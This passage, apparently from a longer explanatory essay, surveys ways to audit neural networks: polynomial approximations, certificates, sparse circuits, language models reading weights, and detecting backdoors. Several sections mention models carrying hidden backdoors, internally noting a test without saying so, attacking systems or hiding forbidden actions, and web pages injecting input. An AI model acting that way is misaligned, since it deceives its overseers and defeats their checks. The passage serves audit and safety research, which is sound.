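However, they couldn't calculate the best quadratic for the mixture directly. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels, and the matrix that records how these products vary together has about 95 billion entries. They started with the much simpler solution for standard Gaussian inputs and improved it by training on samples, so the final approximation depended on data as well as on the formulas.

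They also checked that the approximations captured features the original network relied on, and not just its average outputs. They used the linear approximation to find the ten directions in the images that most affected the digit scores. Removing four of these from every image reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to less than 50%. Removing all ten left it close to guessing, although a person could still read the digits.

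These results don't certify the original network, because the approximation gives no limit on the error for a particular input. An auditor could use the approximation's eigenvectors to find suspicious patterns and then test those patterns on the original network.

If a quadratic isn't accurate enough, it is hard to improve by raising the degree. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, Belrose and Rigg's method requires a tensor with about 1.8 billion entries at degree two and 1.4 trillion at degree three. They consider degree two the highest that is practical for large models.

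## From exact mathematics to claims about behaviour

People who ask for an audit want an answer in ordinary language, such as "this model never writes code that sends passwords to an outside server". The mathematics of polynomial networks gives answers like "this output stays below 3 for every input of length 1 or less". To turn the mathematical result into a claim about behaviour, an auditor has to express the behaviour as a number that the network computes, say what the parts of the network mean, cover every input that could occur, and show that the result holds for the system people use. A mistake in any of these steps can make the final claim false even if the algebra is right.

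### Expressing a behaviour as an output

To prove that a digit classifier never labels a 3 as a 9, it is enough to show that the score for 9 minus the score for 3 is negative for every image of a 3. Specifying that set of images is harder, because there is no formula for which images show a 3. A certificate therefore covers only small changes to particular images of 3s.

A language model also has labelled outputs, one for each token that could come next, so "the model never follows 'my' with 'password'" is a claim about one output. But whether code written by the model sends passwords depends on the whole program, and there are endless ways to write a program that does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever send passwords. The auditor needs a narrower claim, such as that the model never writes the address of an unapproved server. Narrower claims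 are easier to prove but also easier to get round. For example, the model could write code that assembles the address from pieces.

Claims about phrases are easier to handle. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. To prove that the model never generates a particular five-token phrase, it is enough to show that it never generates the fifth token immediately after the first four, whatever came before them.

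An auditor could also choose an internal feature as the output, such as the one in the negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues described. The claim is then about that feature, and the model may be able to produce the same behaviour without the feature.

### Naming the parts

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how much it matters that a network's weights aren't labelled with what they represent. Ahmed trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave all their weights as text to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, which had no tools and couldn't run the networks. One classifier sorted photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude found this split in the last layer's weights and correctly identified the dataset.

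Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, so that the vehicles moved to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Claude found the split at the new positions, but all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong, because it assumed the classes were in their usual order. It took the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse.

Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly worked out that a feature for green favoured output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees. An exact calculation would have confirmed the link between the feature and the output, but it couldn't have corrected the name.

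In a language model, the vocabulary labels the inputs and outputs but not the numbers computed between them. A feature that seems to mean "negation" in the passages researchers have read could mean something else in other passages, and knowing the exact strength of its interactions wouldn't reveal that the label was wrong.

### Covering every possible text

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁷ possible texts of 512 tokens. A certificate can cover them all at once by covering a continuous region that contains them, but the region also contains inputs that no text produces. Suppose a model has only two tokens, represented by the numbers 1 and −1, and its output is

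y = 1 − x²

The output is 0 for both tokens but 1 at x = 0. An upper bound that holds on the whole interval from −1 to 1 therefore can't be lower than 1, although no text produces an output above 0. An auditor can tighten the bound by adding the equation x² = 1 to the certificate. For a real vocabulary, the equations must require each position to hold exactly one token, which takes about 26 million yes-or-no variables for 512 positions.

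In one case the discrete inputs make the problem easier. Take a model with a single layer of bilinear attention and no MLP or normalisation. The score for a chosen next token after a text x₁, …, xₜ is

d(xₜ) + g(xₜ, x₁) + g(xₜ, x₂) + … + g(xₜ, xₜ)

where d is the direct effect of the last token and g is what attention to one position contributes. With rotary position embeddings, g also depends on the distance between the two positions. Once we fix the last token, every remaining term involves at most one other token. We can therefore find the worst text by picking the worst token for each position separately, then repeat this for every possible last token. For 512 positions, this means computing about 1.3 trillion terms, which is feasible, and the result is exact.

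Softmax attention doesn't separate in this way, because changing one token changes the weights on all the others. Bilinear attention also stops separating when we add a second layer, because the first layer's output at each position depends on all the earlier tokens. The best choice at one position then depends on the choices at the rest.

The worst text will often be gibberish. It still counts if users can type whatever they like.

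### Sampling, tools and rounding

A language model usually draws each token at random instead of always choosing the one with the highest score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are never exactly zero. If a forbidden token's score is always at least m below the highest score, its probability is at most e⁻ᵐ. For m = 20 this bound is about two in a billion, so a service that generates a billion tokens would produce the forbidden one at most about twice on average.

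The limit also depends on the temperature, a number the developer divides all the scores by before the softmax. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves the margin and increases the limit from two in a billion to about one in 22,000. The auditor can say "never" if the system chooses only from the k highest-scoring tokens and the auditor can prove that at least k others always score higher than the forbidden one.

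When a model can use tools, part of its behaviour depends on things outside the network. The effect of the command "delete this folder" depends on what is in the folder, which no analysis of the weights can reveal. Web pages and program outputs also become part of the model's input, so someone who controls a web page controls some of the tokens. A proof that covers only ordinary user messages doesn't apply to such a system.

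Rounding has a small effect on average. When Ahmed rounded his classifiers' weights to three decimal places, accuracy changed by at most 0.33 percentage points. For a proof, it matters where the rounding happens. If a developer rounds the stored weights, the network is still a polynomial, and the auditor can analyse the rounded version. But computers also round while they calculate. The number format bfloat16, common in language models, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 becomes 256. If the hardware rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. The deployed network's arithmetic then doesn't exactly follow the rules of algebra, and a certificate is safe only if its margin is larger than the worst rounding error.

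### A toy language with known rules

Research on polynomial language models is still mostly about identifying what their parts do. To make this easier, Riggs invented a toy language whose rules he knows in advance. His project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* describes a model with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs that he trained on this language.

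Some rules concern neighbouring words. After "alice", the next word is "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. After "bob", it is "knows", "likes" or "meets" in the same proportions. The model's direct route from the current word to the scores for the next word is the product of two weight matrices, which is itself a matrix with one entry for each pair of words. Riggs could see these statistics in that matrix without running the model. If the direct route alone determined the prediction, the entry for "alice" and "sees" would exceed the one for "alice" and "helps" by ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25.

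Four other rules connect words up to eight positions apart. For instance, if "beach" appeared earlier and the current word is "big", the next word is "at". Two of the four rules were clearly visible in the attention weights. The other two appeared as negative entries. The values that attention passes on were also negative, so the products were positive, even though the negative entries alone look like the opposite of what the model had learned.

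In bilinear attention, we can reverse the signs of one query matrix and the value matrix together without changing the function, so the sign of an attention weight has no meaning by itself. An auditor has to multiply the parts together before interpreting them.

Riggs knew what to look for, and the rules are far simpler than those of English. He hopes to proceed in rounds, using known mechanisms to build a toy language, studying how a model learns it, and adding what he discovers to the next language. Planned additions include nested brackets and other long-range patterns. He thinks language models could take over the work if enough rounds succeed, because a computer can check whether a simple description reproduces a network's behaviour.

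### Why continue if even small models are hard?

In 2026 Riggs wrote that he couldn't yet interpret a polynomial transformer the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. He found even toy tasks very difficult, despite the advantages of polynomial weights.

He takes this as a reason to continue. Polynomial networks are the easier case, so a researcher who can't explain how one performs a task is probably confused about something more basic than activation functions. For the same reason, he recommends polynomial networks to people working on other theories of neural networks.

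The single-purpose networks Riggs has in mind could run part of an electricity grid or a bank. Biologists could study similar networks to learn how genes regulate one another and develop more targeted medicines. If countries agreed to pause the development of general AI, they could still share single-purpose systems without revealing how to build more general ones. And if safer AI costs more, he wants a working example ready when accidents make people willing to pay for it. He says he can't offer polynomial transformers as that safe alternative yet.

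The case for single-purpose networks is stronger than Riggs's results on language might suggest, because turning the mathematics into a claim about behaviour takes much less work. A controller might read 20 sensors, each with a known range, and output one number, such as a valve setting. Its inputs and outputs already have names, its possible inputs form a box defined by the 20 ranges instead of a set of 10²⁴⁰⁷ texts, and there is no random sampling. "The valve never opens more than halfway" is therefore already a statement about a polynomial, though proving it can still be hard if the network is deep.

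### Making most of the weights zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the parts of a network easier to name by giving each one fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

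The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a part of the network, that could do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines which mark the model uses to close the string. To check a circuit, Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values, and the model could still do the task, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

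A different circuit led to a prediction about behaviour that was more specific and testable than most analyses of a language model's internals have produced. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the circuit should fail on long lists. The full model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

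Polynomial weights alone don't provide such short lists of parts with recognisable roles. But Gao and colleagues' models keep softmax attention and GELU, so there is no single formula for their output. The tests of each circuit also used examples of its task. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 might matter on other texts, so an auditor looking for a hidden trigger would have to explain them too.

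Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. In tests so far, polynomial layers have reduced capability much less than sparsity has.

The two approaches could be combined. A bilinear neuron that takes all 768 inputs on both sides can form 295,296 different products of two inputs. If it took only four on each side, it could form at most 16, few enough for a person to inspect each one.

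### Asking a language model to read the weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that existing language models could read some networks without any special architecture. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools. Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to get stuck repeating itself. By changing 0.016% of the weights, Astra raised Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

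Critics accepted the results but questioned how much understanding they required. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". He used three lines of Python to plot which squares of the screen had the largest weights, and thinks anyone could recognise several of the games from the plots. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Astra read the small networks from raw weights alone, but its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated testing.

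One of Takehi and colleagues' failures is more relevant to an audit. Ahmed reports that Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Astra could tell once it could see their attention patterns, but getting those requires running the models. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that models' ability to do this is still at an early stage and that they lack the precision to fix a fault without causing damage elsewhere.

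Training a language model for this job helps, at least on tiny networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about transformers with about 2,000. Its training examples included faulty networks but none with backdoors. When tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, it detected 94% of the simplest backdoors and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks. At those rates, if one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 200 flagged networks would have one.

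Performance was worse on backdoors designed to leave fainter traces in the weights. Better training can't remove every limit, because cryptographic results show that some planted behaviour can be infeasible to find by inspecting a network or, as Kabra and colleagues note, to trigger by testing it.

Unlike the analysis of polynomial weights, automated readers work on ordinary networks and give answers in plain language. But their judgements may be wrong, whereas an eigenvalue calculation gives a limit that holds for every input in a stated set. They also do poorly at calculations that algebra does well. When Kabra and colleagues had their model simulate one MLP layer in a single step, its accuracy was only 45%, no better than if it had ignored the layer's weights. Accuracy reached 99% on whole transformers when the model handled one weight matrix at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

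In an audit of a polynomial network, code could compute the interaction matrices and their eigenvectors exactly, and a language model could suggest what they mean. Someone would still have to test those suggestions, or the audit might accept a wrong interpretation.

### Partial explanations of large models

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). A Google DeepMind team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

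Lindsey gives practical reasons not to wait for a complete explanation of a model. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss more. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

One of the team's tools translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic's auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.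 Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the auditors checked these findings with other methods.

Such tools work on the largest models, and no analysis of polynomial weights has come close to that scale. But the tools only describe what happens on inputs that someone has run. They can catch a backdoor when it activates, which may be enough for monitoring, but they can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

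Partial methods can also start from weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned language models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous information. Most seemed to hide the information instead of removing it, so a developer who relied on the model's answers might wrongly conclude that it was gone.

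Like tensor similarity, both neuron comparisons need an earlier version of the model. But naming neurons may be easier than researchers used to think, even in a single ordinary model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, have one main job when positive or when negative, counting each sign separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job.

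If he is right, ordinary networks already have parts that people can name, which weakens one argument for changing the architecture. But the neurons of a bilinear layer may not be as easy to name. Each one multiplies two weighted sums, so it outputs 6 when the sums are 3 and 2 and also when they are −3 and −2. A positive output can therefore come from two opposite situations, and an auditor would have to name both.
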